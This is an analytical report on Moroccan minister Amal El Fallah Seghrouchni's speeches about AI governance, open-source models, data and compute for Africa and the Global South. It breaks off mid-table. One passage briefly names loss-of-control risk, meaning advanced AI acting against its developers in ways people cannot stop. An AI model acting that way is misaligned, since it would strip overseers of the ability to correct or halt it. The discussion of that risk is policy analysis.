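# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni's speeches on AI governance for Africa and the Global South

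## Who is Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, and what record is there of her speeches?

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who served from October 2024 to October 2026 as her country's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform. In that post she spoke on artificial intelligence at the United Nations, the World Bank, the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi, and GITEX Africa, a yearly technology fair in Marrakech. She mainly argues that developing countries should help write the rules for AI, and that they need their own data, computing power, skills and research to do so. She entered politics after a long academic career in Paris.

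### Research and university posts

Her field is multi-agent systems, the study of how several programs or robots, each with its own goals and only part of the information, can coordinate without a central controller. *EL FALLAH SEGHROUCHNI Amal*, her profile at SCAI, Sorbonne University's centre for AI, lists a 2000 paper on how selfish agents form coalitions, another on CLAIM, a programming language for mobile agents, and several on patrolling, in which a team of agents must keep returning to a set of places so that none goes too long without a visit. She worked with Mehdi Othmani-Guibourg and Jean-Loup Farges on decentralised patrol strategies that rely on estimates of how long places have gone unvisited, and on neural networks that generate the patrol routes.

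She was a professor at Sorbonne University and a researcher in its computer science laboratory, LIP6, where she led the multi-agent team from 2006 to 2021, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*. She was also a commissioner of GC REAIM, an international commission on the responsible military use of AI. She held a chair in AI for radar at the Sorbonne's AI centre in Abu Dhabi, with funding from the defence company Thales, and in 2020 she was general chair of AAMAS, a leading conference in her field. Ai movement's *Biography* credits her with more than 200 articles, 24 books (including conference proceedings) and 33 doctoral students, while HCSS gives the number of students as 35. Her employers and hosts wrote these profiles, so the profiles are good evidence of the posts she held but weaker evidence of her standing.

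Ai movement, also spelled AI Movement, is the International Center for Artificial Intelligence of Morocco, part of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P). El Fallah Seghrouchni was its executive president from its creation in 2022 and later became its honorary president, according to UM6P's *AI Mouvement Restructures Its Governance to Strengthen Ethical and Sustainable AI*. Btissam El Khamlichi, a professor at the centre, took over as general director. The centre has more than 30 AI specialists. It is a UNESCO "Category 2" centre, which means that it works under the auspices of the UN agency for education, science and culture but is not part of it.

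### Her seat at UNESCO

In March 2020 she joined COMEST, UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. According to SCAI's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics* (2020), COMEST is an advisory body of eighteen scholars who formulate ethical principles for decision-makers, and UNESCO's director-general picks them as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. Her first term ran to 2023. UNESCO must have renewed it, because its *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) gives her dates as 2020 to 2027. That list came out two months before she entered government, so it doesn't show whether she kept the seat as a minister.

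This commission is separate from the group that drafted the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of non-binding ethical standards that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. An Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 independent experts wrote the first draft, and states then negotiated the text at a meeting with around 300 participants from 102 member states and observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). UNESCO helps governments apply the Recommendation, chiefly through a "readiness assessment" of the country and an ethics impact assessment, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

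In 2020, Morocco's state news agency, MAP, reported El Fallah Seghrouchni's appointment to COMEST. The same report named another Moroccan academic, Fatima Roumate, as UNESCO's choice for the international group that would draft recommendations on AI ethics. The Embassy of Morocco's *Morocco Advocates for a Balanced Approach to AI Development* (2025), which summarizes a speech by El Fallah Seghrouchni, credits the country with a part in the "first global ethical framework for AI" through a UNESCO expert committee. That credit fits Roumate's seat better than El Fallah Seghrouchni's, though the experts served as independents, not as representatives of Morocco.

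### In government, 2024 to 2026

She joined the government on 23 October 2024, according to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, and succeeded Ghita Mezzour. As a minister delegate, she ranked below a full minister and reported directly to the head of government. Her title covered digital transition and civil service reform but did not mention AI.

She no longer holds the post. After the election of 23 September 2026, King Mohammed VI swore in a new government under Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri on 16 October. *King Mohammed VI Chairs Appointment Ceremony of New Moroccan Cabinet* (Al Mouahidi, 2026) lists Ahmed Rahhou as Minister of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Transformation and Administrative Reform. El Fallah Seghrouchni handed over to him in Rabat on 19 October. *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Hespress, 2026), which uses copy from MAP, covers her remarks at the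 ceremony. She said her ministry's achievements included the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy, a national conference on AI, a plan for reforming the administration and a national AI roadmap. She said the roadmap aimed to move from consuming technology to being able to produce it, and so to protect the country's digital sovereignty.

### Terms that recur in her speeches

"Global South" is a political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It includes Morocco, which is well north of the equator, but not Australia, and its members differ widely in wealth. El Fallah Seghrouchni often focuses on a smaller group. In the United Nations' *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models* (2026), which contains her fullest surviving speech, she referred three times to "Africa and the Arab states", while the moderator spoke of the Global South.

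Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems need. Training a model takes compute, and so does running it each time someone uses it. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A country may therefore have enough compute to run a model that others have trained and still be far from able to build one.

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the data, infrastructure and software on which it depends. Politicians use the term loosely, for anything from storing tax records on home soil to full self-sufficiency in technology. El Fallah Seghrouchni's use falls between these. At the World Bank in March 2025, according to the Embassy of Morocco, she described a "hybrid approach" in which states control critical infrastructure and sensitive data but otherwise take part in an open and collaborative AI ecosystem.

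Two UN undertakings also come up often. The Global Digital Compact is a 2024 agreement among UN member states on digital cooperation, including commitments on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a UN meeting open to every member state, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A scientific panel supplies it with evidence. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years from February 2026. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to China Daily (2026). Like the UNESCO Recommendation, neither the Compact nor the Dialogue can oblige a state to do anything, which limits any claim that a country is "making the rules" by taking part.

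### What survives of the speeches

The best record of any speech she has given as minister is a United Nations transcript from June 2026. She was opening a roundtable on open-source AI (models that others may download and adapt) during UN Open Source Week, and the transcript covers her full remarks, roughly 800 words. But speech recognition software produced it, and the United Nations warns that it is not an official record. It misspells her name as "El Falaa Sogrouchni" and describes a hub that Morocco runs with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) as "Collide with UNDP", where she probably said "co-led".

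Errors like these do no harm because anyone can see them. A worse one is in a sentence about what open models make possible, where the transcript has "from conception to contribution". She almost certainly said "from consumption", because the neighbouring phrases, "from access to capability" and "from dependency to shared sovereignty", each move from a weak position to a strong one. The wrong word is plausible enough that someone could quote it without noticing the error. The software made a similar mistake when another speaker, New York State's chief AI officer, discussed the low running costs of open-source models. It produced "OpenAI tools", which names a company best known for closed models.

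The record of her other speeches is much thinner. The Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Amal El Fallah* lists her for a session on transparency and explainability in December 2024 but doesn't include what she said. MAP's *Morocco Joins AI Action Summit, Backs $400 Million Initiative* (2025) attributes two statements to her from the Paris summit. Both are paraphrased, and she made at least one of them to the news agency rather than in a speech. The embassy's account of her World Bank speech is longer and has two passages in quotation marks. French-language press reports cover Geneva, including La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026), which places her at the opening ceremony, and Le Matin's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni prend part au Dialogue mondial sur la gouvernance* (2026). The record of her GITEX Africa and New Delhi speeches also consists of press and official summaries. Shortly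 before she took office, while still a professor, she gave an address on multilingualism and AI to the summit of French-speaking countries. UM6P's *Professor Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni participated in the 19th edition* gives its title and theme.

| Date | Occasion and place | Audience | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, before she took office | Francophonie Summit, Villers-Cotterêts and Paris | About a hundred state and government delegations | UM6P notice with title and theme |
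| 16 December 2024 | Internet Governance Forum, Riyadh | Governments, companies, civil society | Internet Governance Forum listing only |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | World leaders and industry | MAP dispatch, in paraphrase |
| 18–19 March 2025 | Digital summit at the World Bank, Washington | Officials, experts, industry leaders | Embassy of Morocco summary with two quotations |
| April 2025 | GITEX Africa, Marrakech | Start-ups, investors, officials | Press and official summaries |
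| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Governments and companies | Press and official summaries |
| April 2026 | GITEX Africa, Marrakech | Start-ups, investors, officials | Press and official summaries |
| June 2026 | Roundtable at UN Open Source Week, New York | UNDP staff; officials from Kazakhstan, Japan and New York State, among others | United Nations automatic transcript, complete |
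| 6–7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | UN member states | Reports in French by La Nouvelle Tribune and Le Matin |

Only the June 2026 speech can be quoted closely, and only where the sentence makes sense as it stands. It is safer to summarize the others. Much of the coverage is in French or Arabic, so an English phrase attributed to her may be a translator's choice, and little should be concluded from whether she said "sovereignty" or "autonomy".

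The summaries can also contain factual errors. According to the embassy, she told the World Bank audience that Morocco had set up Africa's largest data centre in 2020, "with a capacity of 3.1 petaflops". A petaflop is a measure of computer speed, equal to a thousand million million calculations a second, so the figure must describe a supercomputer. The confusion could be hers, the embassy's or a translator's. The summaries are also selective. MAP belongs to the Moroccan state and the embassy represents it, so neither has much reason to report an awkward question from the audience or an admission that a project is late.

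Even perfect transcripts would not separate her own views from the government's, since a minister speaks for a government. In the June 2026 speech she never says "I". The sentences begin "For Morocco", "Our ambition" or "We seek". Her successor's language is also close to hers. On 13 October 2026, three days before the change of government, *IA : le Maroc veut être aussi du côté des concepteurs* (Senhaji, 2026) described the national roadmap, AI Made in Morocco, as a sign that the country wants to design technology and not only use it. Le Matin's *Rahhou détaille les grands chantiers de l’intelligence artificielle au Maroc* (2026) reports that a month later Rahhou said Morocco means to become an active player in developing AI. That ambition is state policy, whether or not the idea was originally hers.

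Some of her themes look like her own. She spoke about AI and the survival of languages at the Francophonie Summit before she became a minister, and her Ai movement biography, which also predates her time in government, mentions an interest in ethics, gender, inclusion and social justice. It is fair to treat a point as her conviction if she made it both as an academic and as a minister. Points that appear only after October 2024 may be hers or the government's.

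## Why does she say developing countries must help write the rules for AI?

El Fallah Seghrouchni gave her fullest explanation of why developing countries must help write the rules for AI in June 2026, when she opened the roundtable on open-source AI in New York. She said that organisations outside Africa and the Arab world design, train and govern many of the foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other people build applications. The data, languages and values behind these models "do not always reflect our societies", she said, according to the United Nations transcript. Governments and companies in her region still adopt them, and the models then shape public knowledge, services and decisions without the region's full participation. She described countries in that position as "rule-takers", living with effects they did not choose. She wanted Africa and the Arab states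 to become "builders, contributors, and rule makers".

She gave no example, but suppose a Moroccan benefits office uses a foreign model to answer enquiries. The model was trained mostly on English and French text, so it handles Amazigh badly, and where its training data covers little Moroccan law, it relies on another country's. The people who get wrong answers had no say in how the developer chose the training data or tested the model.

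The factual part of her argument is well supported. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that a couple of economies hold most of the infrastructure and leading models, and that most countries therefore fail to take part in setting standards. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first day's plenary, includes his remarks. Other governments share her conclusion. Kenya's representative warned that the Global South could remain a consumer of technologies it did not shape while bearing harms it did not create. On the second day, Pakistan's minister said that inclusion means "a voice in writing the rules", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

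That complaint does not directly show why developing countries must help write international rules, though. Better data might improve a model's poor Amazigh, but an international rule won't. Morocco can also decide by its own law which systems its ministries may buy and what checks those systems must pass. A seat in international talks matters for things that national law can't easily control, such as how a foreign developer tests its models. El Fallah Seghrouchni did not give this reason explicitly in New York, but Somalia's minister did in Geneva, arguing that no single country, or even regional bloc, can govern AI effectively alone.

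### The GITEX Africa addresses and the "third way"

Her 2025 address in Marrakech was mostly about business. According to MAP, she said that nearly 40% of the start-ups at the fair were building AI into their core products and services, which she saw as a sign of a deeper change in how innovation works. She also said that Morocco was helping lay the foundations for a future in which AI benefits everyone.

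The 40% figure shows that start-ups want AI, but not who controls the AI they use. A start-up that adds AI to its product by paying a foreign company for access to a model depends on that company's prices and terms. In the language of her New York speech, it would still be a user. The figure also doesn't measure African start-ups in particular, since the fair drew exhibitors from more than 130 countries. MAP reports her as saying in the same address that the digital economy accounts for 15% of world GDP, or about $6,500 billion, but 15% of world GDP would be more than twice that sum.

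She was more political a year later, when she opened the 2026 fair on 7 April and said that Morocco could offer a "third way" in digital technology and AI instead of competing directly with the global powers. *GITEX Africa 2026* (Zemlaoui, 2026) lists the four pillars of this approach: practical technological sovereignty that serves the public interest; a modernity that respects national character; balanced technological strength linking Africa, Europe and the Atlantic; and a central role for Morocco in international dialogue on AI, including as a host for discussions of AI ethics.

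Medias24's *GITEX Africa 2026* (2026) reports her argument that emerging countries need their own AI strategy because the United States, China and the European Union are investing heavily in the technology. She called for new international alliances and described Morocco as a bridge between regions and a balancing power. She also urged preparation for quantum technologies, which could affect data security.

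Neither account contains a rule that the third way would adopt and the large powers would reject. Neither makes clear whether a third-way country would license powerful models, make developers liable for harm or require companies to store data locally. The new allies are not named either. The label is also vague, because she mentioned three large powers and did not say which two ways hers would be an alternative to. So far, the third way describes the position Morocco wants to hold between other countries, but not policies that a regulator in Dakar or Amman could apply.

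Other countries also want to act as a bridge. In Geneva, Thailand offered itself as a "trusted convener" and a testing ground for AI governance, and said emerging economies should be architects and not passive adopters. Saudi Arabia called itself the "partner of choice", Qatar announced a global coalition on AI, and Kazakhstan promoted regional centres for testing digital solutions. Morocco's advantage is that it belongs to both the African Union and the Arab League, as El Fallah Seghrouchni pointed out in New York. That helps if the two blocs want a go-between, but African states that already speak for themselves in Geneva may not need one.

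### UNESCO and the 2024 resolution

She treats the United Nations and its agencies as the places where developing countries can write rules. *Morocco Advances AI and Digital Partnerships in Geneva* (Manlaykhaaf, 2026) reports that she cited Morocco's contribution to the UNESCO Recommendation while in Geneva. She was referring to her country's work, not her own on COMEST.

The Recommendation is a useful precedent for her because states at every level of development negotiated it. Some have since put UNESCO's help to use. The Maldives told the Geneva meeting that it had completed South Asia's first national AI readiness assessment with UNESCO, and Kenya plans to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 with a course from UNESCO and Oxford. But a government can help adopt principles and still lack the means to apply them. Chad's minister praised the 2021 text as a reference for the continent, then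 said that it was not enough and that Chad still had no general framework for AI.

Morocco claims a leading role in the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024. The non-binding text encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and asks states to narrow digital divides. At the June 2026 roundtable, a UNDP official said that Morocco had co-led the resolution with the United States and was the only developing country to do so. iAfrica also reports that the two countries "spearheaded" it and that more than 120 states co-sponsored it.

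Both accounts have a Moroccan connection. UNDP is Morocco's partner in the D4SD Hub, and iAfrica was reporting on a speech by Omar Hilale, Morocco's ambassador to the UN in New York. The UN's news service called the text a US-led draft when the Assembly adopted it. The descriptions are compatible if the United States led and Morocco was its closest partner among developing countries, but they do not show that the two countries had equal influence on the wording. El Fallah Seghrouchni can cite the resolution as a national achievement, though the Assembly adopted it seven months before she took office.

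The partnership lasted. Hilale and his American counterpart later set up a Group of Friends on AI, an informal circle of more than 60 states, which they still co-chaired in mid-2026. Zambia spoke in Geneva for a separate Group of Friends for AI capacity building, which China's minister promised to use to support the Global South. Morocco's diplomacy on AI therefore relies on Washington more than the phrase "third way" suggests, and the two partners want different things. Hilale has called for an inclusive global framework, while the US representative told the Geneva meeting that voluntary cooperation between government and industry is the only approach to AI security agile enough to work.

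### Geneva and accountability for AI agents

El Fallah Seghrouchni attended the Dialogue in July 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the Moroccan delegation also included Hilale and Omar Zniber, the ambassador to the UN in Geneva. On the sidelines she met Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, whom Manlaykhaaf misidentifies as Clara Chappaz. Le Hénanff told the plenary that Morocco was one of the backers of a G7 effort to protect children's rights in relation to AI. The G7 is a group of rich countries that does not include Morocco.

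Her most specific proposal in Geneva was a new accountability framework for agentic AI, which carries out a task in several steps, often by using other software, without a person approving each step. Manlaykhaaf links the proposal to the meeting with the French minister but also mentions a panel discussion, so the setting is uncertain. El Fallah Seghrouchni said that Morocco handles nearly 52 million administrative transactions a year, and that it is very hard to find the exact source of a malfunction at that scale.

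The figure is about 142,000 transactions a day. If automated systems handled all of them and failed once in a thousand times, they would produce 52,000 faulty results a year. Suppose one agent reads an application, another checks it against a register and a third issues the decision. A wrongly refused permit could come from the first agent's misreading, an out-of-date register, a garbled message between agents or the way the ministry set up the chain. Several companies may have supplied the parts. The citizen will blame the ministry, which may not be able to inspect any of the models.

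The problem falls within her own academic field. A working group of the UN's scientific panel identified the same gap, reporting that no established framework exists for monitoring the steps that agents take on their own in such chains. Costa Rica's minister, reporting back from a thematic session, called for a clear division of responsibility among developers, deployers and operators, and for records that make decisions traceable. Singapore has already published guidelines on agents.

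Manlaykhaaf does not report how El Fallah Seghrouchni would divide the blame, whether her framework would be national or international, or how many of the 52 million transactions involve AI. Still, her proposal is more useful than the third way because it identifies a problem that a rule could solve. For example, requiring suppliers to log each agent's actions would help any government that buys such systems. The requirement would also be easier to impose if many governments demanded it together.

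### Who takes part in AI governance?

Before the Geneva meeting, Hilale gave figures for the exclusion she describes. According to iAfrica, he said that only seven developed countries take part in all the major international initiatives on AI governance, and that 118 countries take part in none. The numbers come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

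The advisory body had looked at seven initiatives outside the United Nations, including the principles of the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries), a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Only G7 members could belong to all seven, because one was a G7 statement. A country that helped negotiate the UNESCO Recommendation could still be among the 118, because the sample left out UN work. The count also predates the Paris and New Delhi summits. It is good evidence that small groups of countries wrote much of the early text on AI, but it does not show that 118 countries had no say anywhere.

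The advisory body's figure doesn't count UN meetings, so the 2026 Dialogue could not change it. But the Dialogue did include most of the 118 missing states. The co-chairs counted nearly 170 of the UN's 193 members among those represented, so even if every absent member was one of the 118, roughly 90 of the 118 took part.

Attending the Dialogue gave developing countries limited influence. Most national speakers had three minutes before the microphone cut out, and the co-chairs closed the government session while some states were still waiting to speak, though those states could email their statements. The formal result is a summary by the co-chairs. Austria wanted a binding global framework and Eswatini wanted enforceable rules, but the Dialogue had no power to create either. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

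A Moroccan ambassador at the June roundtable, whom the transcript does not name, saw a different problem. He said that few African countries attend when Morocco calls meetings on AI in New York, and that he could not explain their lack of interest. If he is right, some countries are absent by choice or because of staffing, and new forums will not change that. He may have been too pessimistic about the continent. He also said that fewer than 10% of African countries had a national AI strategy, which would mean five at most. Speakers in New York and Geneva mentioned strategies or policies in Kenya, Lesotho, Nigeria, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, which brings the total to six with Morocco.

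In Geneva, 20 of the 56 speakers in the two government sessions represented African states, a larger share than Africa's share of UN membership. Ministers are evidently willing to travel to a large annual event. But diplomats negotiate General Assembly resolutions in New York, in long rounds of meetings that attract little attention, and a country probably loses more by missing those meetings than by missing a speech in Geneva.

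Travel is another barrier. Linda Bonyo, founder of the African organisation Lawyers Hub, told the closing plenary that visa refusals had kept invited Africans away from Geneva. She said attending cost an African participant €2,500 on average, compared with €200 for some others, but gave no source for those figures. Visa problems can explain why activists and researchers miss a meeting in Switzerland, but not why diplomats already posted to New York stay away from one there.

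Speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, Uruguay's representative said that countries need infrastructure, skills, finance and technology before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance. India's minister said much the same, and Indonesia's asked for "capacity before compliance". A delegation without engineers can attend a session on testing standards but will struggle to judge whether a proposed test is any good.

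Rules can also hurt the countries that help to write them. Malawi's minister said that his country lacks scale but is expected to meet the same high standards as others, so it must either accept unacceptable risks or fall behind. A larger role in rule-making would help Malawi only if its negotiators used it to win standards that a poor state can afford. El Fallah Seghrouchni accepts much of this. In New York she said that openness achieves little without data, compute, skills and institutions. She has not said whether a country short of money should first seek a role in rule-making or build the capacity to use it.

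### The risks she names and the ones she leaves out

Most of the dangers she describes come from institutions' ordinary use of AI. At Morocco's first national AI conference, held in Salé in 2025, she said that AI could either reinforce inequality or promote social justice, and that it challenged established ideas of equity, reliability and sovereignty (MEA Tech Watch, *Morocco’s Deputy Minister Stresses AI Integration as Key to National Sovereignty*). In New York she also warned about dependence on foreign technology and models that fit local societies badly. In Geneva she raised concerns about privacy and errors that nobody can trace.

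In the New York transcript and the reports of her remarks in Marrakech, Salé and Geneva, she does not mention loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop. She does not mention autonomous weapons either, although she sat on an international commission on military AI. These omissions are only weak evidence of what she thinks, since most of her speeches survive only in summary.

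The risk of losing control of AI would nevertheless strengthen her case. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told the closing panel in Geneva that such risks cross borders, so countries with no say in governing AI are exposed to them too. He concluded that closing the AI divide and governing the risks are one agenda. Morocco can adapt a model that works poorly in Darija, or refuse to buy it, but it would have neither option if a developer on another continent lost control of a powerful system. Only international rules could give Morocco any influence over how that developer behaves beforehand.

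## What does she say Africa lacks, and how would she close the gap?

In February 2026 El Fallah Seghrouchni told a ministerial round table in New Delhi that AI "must not become an invisible frontier" between those with computing power, data and talent and those without them, according to Le7tv's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Highlights in New Delhi Morocco’s Vision*. She wanted to prevent a "two-speed AI", and said Morocco would take part as a producer and partner, not just a user. She presented AI Made in Morocco, the national roadmap towards 2030, as the plan for achieving this.

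### The roadmap and its targets

The roadmap has three pillars. "Sovereignty and trust" would give Morocco a national framework for responsible AI, rules for handling data securely, and cloud computing under its own control. "Innovation and competitiveness" covers shared digital platforms, research, and products that fit Moroccan needs. "Impact and adoption" means using AI in health, education, agriculture, energy and public services, with measurable results.

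She gave the most figures on talent. She said Morocco had 8,000 digital graduates a year and aimed for 22,500 by 2027. More than 500 accredited programmes had 22,649 students in fields such as AI, data science and cybersecurity. The Job in Tech scheme aimed to retrain 14,000 people over three years and had 2,664 in training. More than 550 doctoral scholarships would follow by 2027.

The enrolment figure looks too low for the graduate target. If courses last three years and nobody drops out, 22,649 students yield about 7,500 graduates a year, slightly fewer than Morocco has now. Reaching 22,500 graduates a year would take about 67,500 students. The target looks plausible only if the 22,649 are a single year's intake, or if many more students are on courses that the figure leaves out. Graduates may also emigrate. The Moroccan ambassador at the June 2026 roundtable said that thousands of African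 and Arab engineers work in the North, and asked only that they give some of their time to their home countries.

In New Delhi she credited the work on sovereignty and trust with lifting Morocco 14 places, to 87th, in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* confirms that Morocco was 87th in the first release, but that release contained errors. In the corrected edition, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) published a month before she spoke, Morocco is 86th of 195 countries.

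The 14-place climb is less reliable. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators and covered 188 countries, according to Tashkent Times. For 2025, Oxford Insights changed the question it was asking and moved to 69 indicators, so some of the climb may come from the new method. *Morocco Among Top 5 African Countries in Terms of AI Readiness* (Simpara, 2023) also reported that Morocco ranked 88th in the 2023 edition, before it fell to about 101st and then recovered.

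In the scores behind its 2025 rank, Morocco gets 78.75 out of 100 for governance, level with Rwanda, which fits her account of what has gone well. It gets 34.90 for public sector adoption, the area closest to her ministry's work, against a world average of 54. For policy capacity it gets 23, compared with 69 for Kenya and 100 for Egypt. Eight African countries rank above Morocco, though she told the World Bank that it might lead the continent by 2030.

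### What open-source AI gives a state

In her June 2026 speech in New York, she explained how a country without leading AI companies could come to produce AI. She said open-source AI lets states, researchers and start-ups understand and audit the technology, adapt it to their languages and laws, and eventually contribute to it.

If the benefits office answers enquiries with a closed foreign model, every question goes to the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model or its price. If the model is open, the office can copy its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, onto machines in Morocco. Auditors can then test the same version repeatedly with thousands of questions about Moroccan law, and no citizen's file has to leave the country. Engineers can train the copy further on Moroccan rulings and forms. Once it works, another ministry can reuse it, usually without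 a licence fee.

Auditing is limited, though, because many developers of open models release the weights but not the training data. An auditor can discover that a model gets Moroccan inheritance law wrong, but not which documents caused the error. And no one can read the weights the way a programmer reads code. With open weights, a state can therefore test and change a model more easily than it can "understand" one.

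Japan's delegate at the same roundtable, who heads the data unit of the country's Digital Agency, gave an example of contributing from ordinary software. International standards once couldn't handle vertical Japanese text, so Japanese engineers wrote a fix and contributed it to the standard for web pages. The code later helped with Arabic and Mongolian scripts. This is the best support anyone at the meeting offered for El Fallah Seghrouchni's hope that users of open technology can become rule-makers, though the engineers did it by solving a problem that others shared.

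She says openness needs trusted data, compute, skills, governance and institutional ownership to have a lasting effect. Without computing power, cybersecurity and reliable hosting, she said, it remains theoretical. A ministry needs suitable machines to run the weights it downloads and engineers to adapt them. "Institutional ownership" presumably means that some office has to keep the system working after the pilot project ends. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, took the same position a month later. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) recommends open-source AI as protection against lock-in to one supplier, and adds that access without the ability to use it does not amount to inclusion.

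New York State's chief AI officer described the practical burden of those conditions. Her team works for 57 agencies with about 130,000 staff, and has built a procurement tool from open-source AI. It likes open models because regulated health and criminal-justice data can stay on government premises, and because vendors charge for closed models by use, so the most enthusiastic engineers cost the most. But the state must pay to host open models, and must maintain them itself because there is no vendor to call. It must also deal with security problems that a vendor would at least partly handle, such as a model writing vulnerable code into a critical system. Licences are sometimes unclear about where the training data came from.

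El Fallah Seghrouchni's conditions cover most of this list. Skilled staff can maintain a model, local infrastructure can host it, and her fourth requirement, governance, includes security. She did not say what any of these would cost. New York can spread the expense of a specialist team over 57 agencies, while a small African state might need nearly the same team for a handful of ministries. Such a state might do better to pay for a closed service until it can share the cost of a team with its neighbours.

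### The data factory and the language models

For data, she proposes a "national data factory" that would turn public data into structured, secure material that AI systems can use, while protecting privacy. Morocco was still working on it in June 2026. She did not describe the process, but preparing a court ruling, for example, would probably involve scanning the paper, correcting the text, removing names, labelling the subject and recording who may use the result. She also wants a national software forge, where administrations share code, and public APIs, which let one program use another. Developers could then reuse components that the state has already checked.

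The roadmap also includes national models for Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak every day, differs a good deal from the written standard, borrows from French, and has no single accepted spelling. Amazigh, or Berber, is an official language with several regional varieties and its own alphabet, but it has far less published text than Arabic or French. A UNDP official at the roundtable said that most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages are absent from training data.

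A data factory fed with government records will help some of these languages more than others. Moroccan officials write mainly in standard Arabic and French, so a model trained on their files can learn Moroccan law and procedure but not much Darija. To teach it Darija, developers need recorded speech, messages and broadcasts, and people to transcribe and check them. The state mostly doesn't own this material. Amazigh needs the same work, with fewer texts to start from.

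Japan's delegate put more weight on local test data. His programme had leading lawyers write 140 multiple-choice questions on difficult areas of Japanese law to test whether AI models had learned it. On seven questions, three models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official one. The lawyers checked again and found human errors or ambiguities in four of the seven. He concluded that local test data may matter more than computing resources, because a country that relies on outsiders' data to grade a model lets others "define your truth".

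Four bad questions in 140 is about 3%, enough to make it hard to tell which of two good models is better. There may have been more, since the lawyers rechecked only the questions where all three models disagreed with them. The experiment shows that good tests are hard to write and worth having. It doesn't show that they matter more than compute, which is an easy claim for a country as well equipped as Japan to make. The attraction for Morocco is that a few hundred questions on Moroccan law would take some lawyers' time and almost no chips. El Fallah Seghrouchni asked for "trusted data" but spoke of data as material for building AI, not for testing it, and her case for auditing depends on both.

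### Would open models end dependence?

At the World Bank in March 2025, she called her hybrid approach a "balanced strategy" that combines the advantages of global AI systems with local and sovereign capabilities, according to La Vie éco's *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither that account nor the Embassy of Morocco's mentions open-source models. In the 2025 version, a state has to weigh sovereignty against openness. By June 2026 she had dropped the idea of a trade-off: "openness is not the opposite of sovereignty. It is one of its conditions."

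The practical arrangement is much the same in both speeches. The machines and sensitive records stay in the country, and at least some of the technology comes from abroad. A critic could object that a state that adapts a foreign model still depends on its foreign provider.

The best open models at the end of 2026 are Chinese. In January Iida and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rival Western models and cost a fraction as much to develop. They expected a sharper division between a few "model makers" and the "model takers" who manage the effects. They also praised K2 Think, an open reasoning model from a university in Abu Dhabi, which its developers say outperforms models up to 20 times its size. The university built K2 Think on Qwen2.5, an earlier Alibaba model, so it is not entirely the Arab-made AI that El Fallah Seghrouchni wants.

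K2 Think supports both sides of the argument. An Arab university produced a strong model without paying to train one from scratch, which it could not have done with a closed system. Yet Alibaba had already made the basic choices about data and design in Qwen2.5, the model underneath K2 Think. The university can keep its copy of Qwen2.5 for as long as it likes, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. If Alibaba stopped releasing new models openly, however, states and institutions that build on them would fall behind within a year or two.

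Her conditions don't address the supply of chips. Iida and colleagues note that the US Commerce Department had to approve exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Saudi and Emirati companies. Those buyers were rich and well connected. El Fallah Seghrouchni's demand for "sovereign infrastructure" would put data centres on Moroccan soil and under Moroccan law, but the processors inside them would still be foreign. Her conditions therefore address the objections about hosting, maintenance and security much better than the ones about who makes the models and the hardware.

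### How much is 3.1 petaflops?

The 3.1-petaflop facility she cited at the World Bank is Toubkal, a 2020 Dell supercomputer at UM6P's African Supercomputing Centre in Benguerir. UM6P announced the supercomputer together with the data centre that houses it, which probably explains why summaries of her speech call it a data centre. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, reports on its page *Mohammed VI Polytechnic University* that Toubkal scored 3.16 petaflops on the standard test and has a theoretical peak of 5.01. It ranked 98th in the world in November 2020 and 383rd five years later.

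Converting that into AI chips depends on how precise the calculations are. The standard test uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits and suit weather forecasts and physics. AI can use 16 bits or fewer, and chips can do many more of these less precise calculations per second. Japan's Fugaku, for example, scored 442 petaflops on the standard test but peaks above 1,000 at lower precision, according to TOP500 (2021).

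The fair comparison sets Toubkal's 64-bit peak against the 64-bit peak that Nvidia publishes for its chips:

| Nvidia chip | 64-bit peak per chip | Chips needed to match Toubkal's 5.01 petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 67 teraflops | about 75 |
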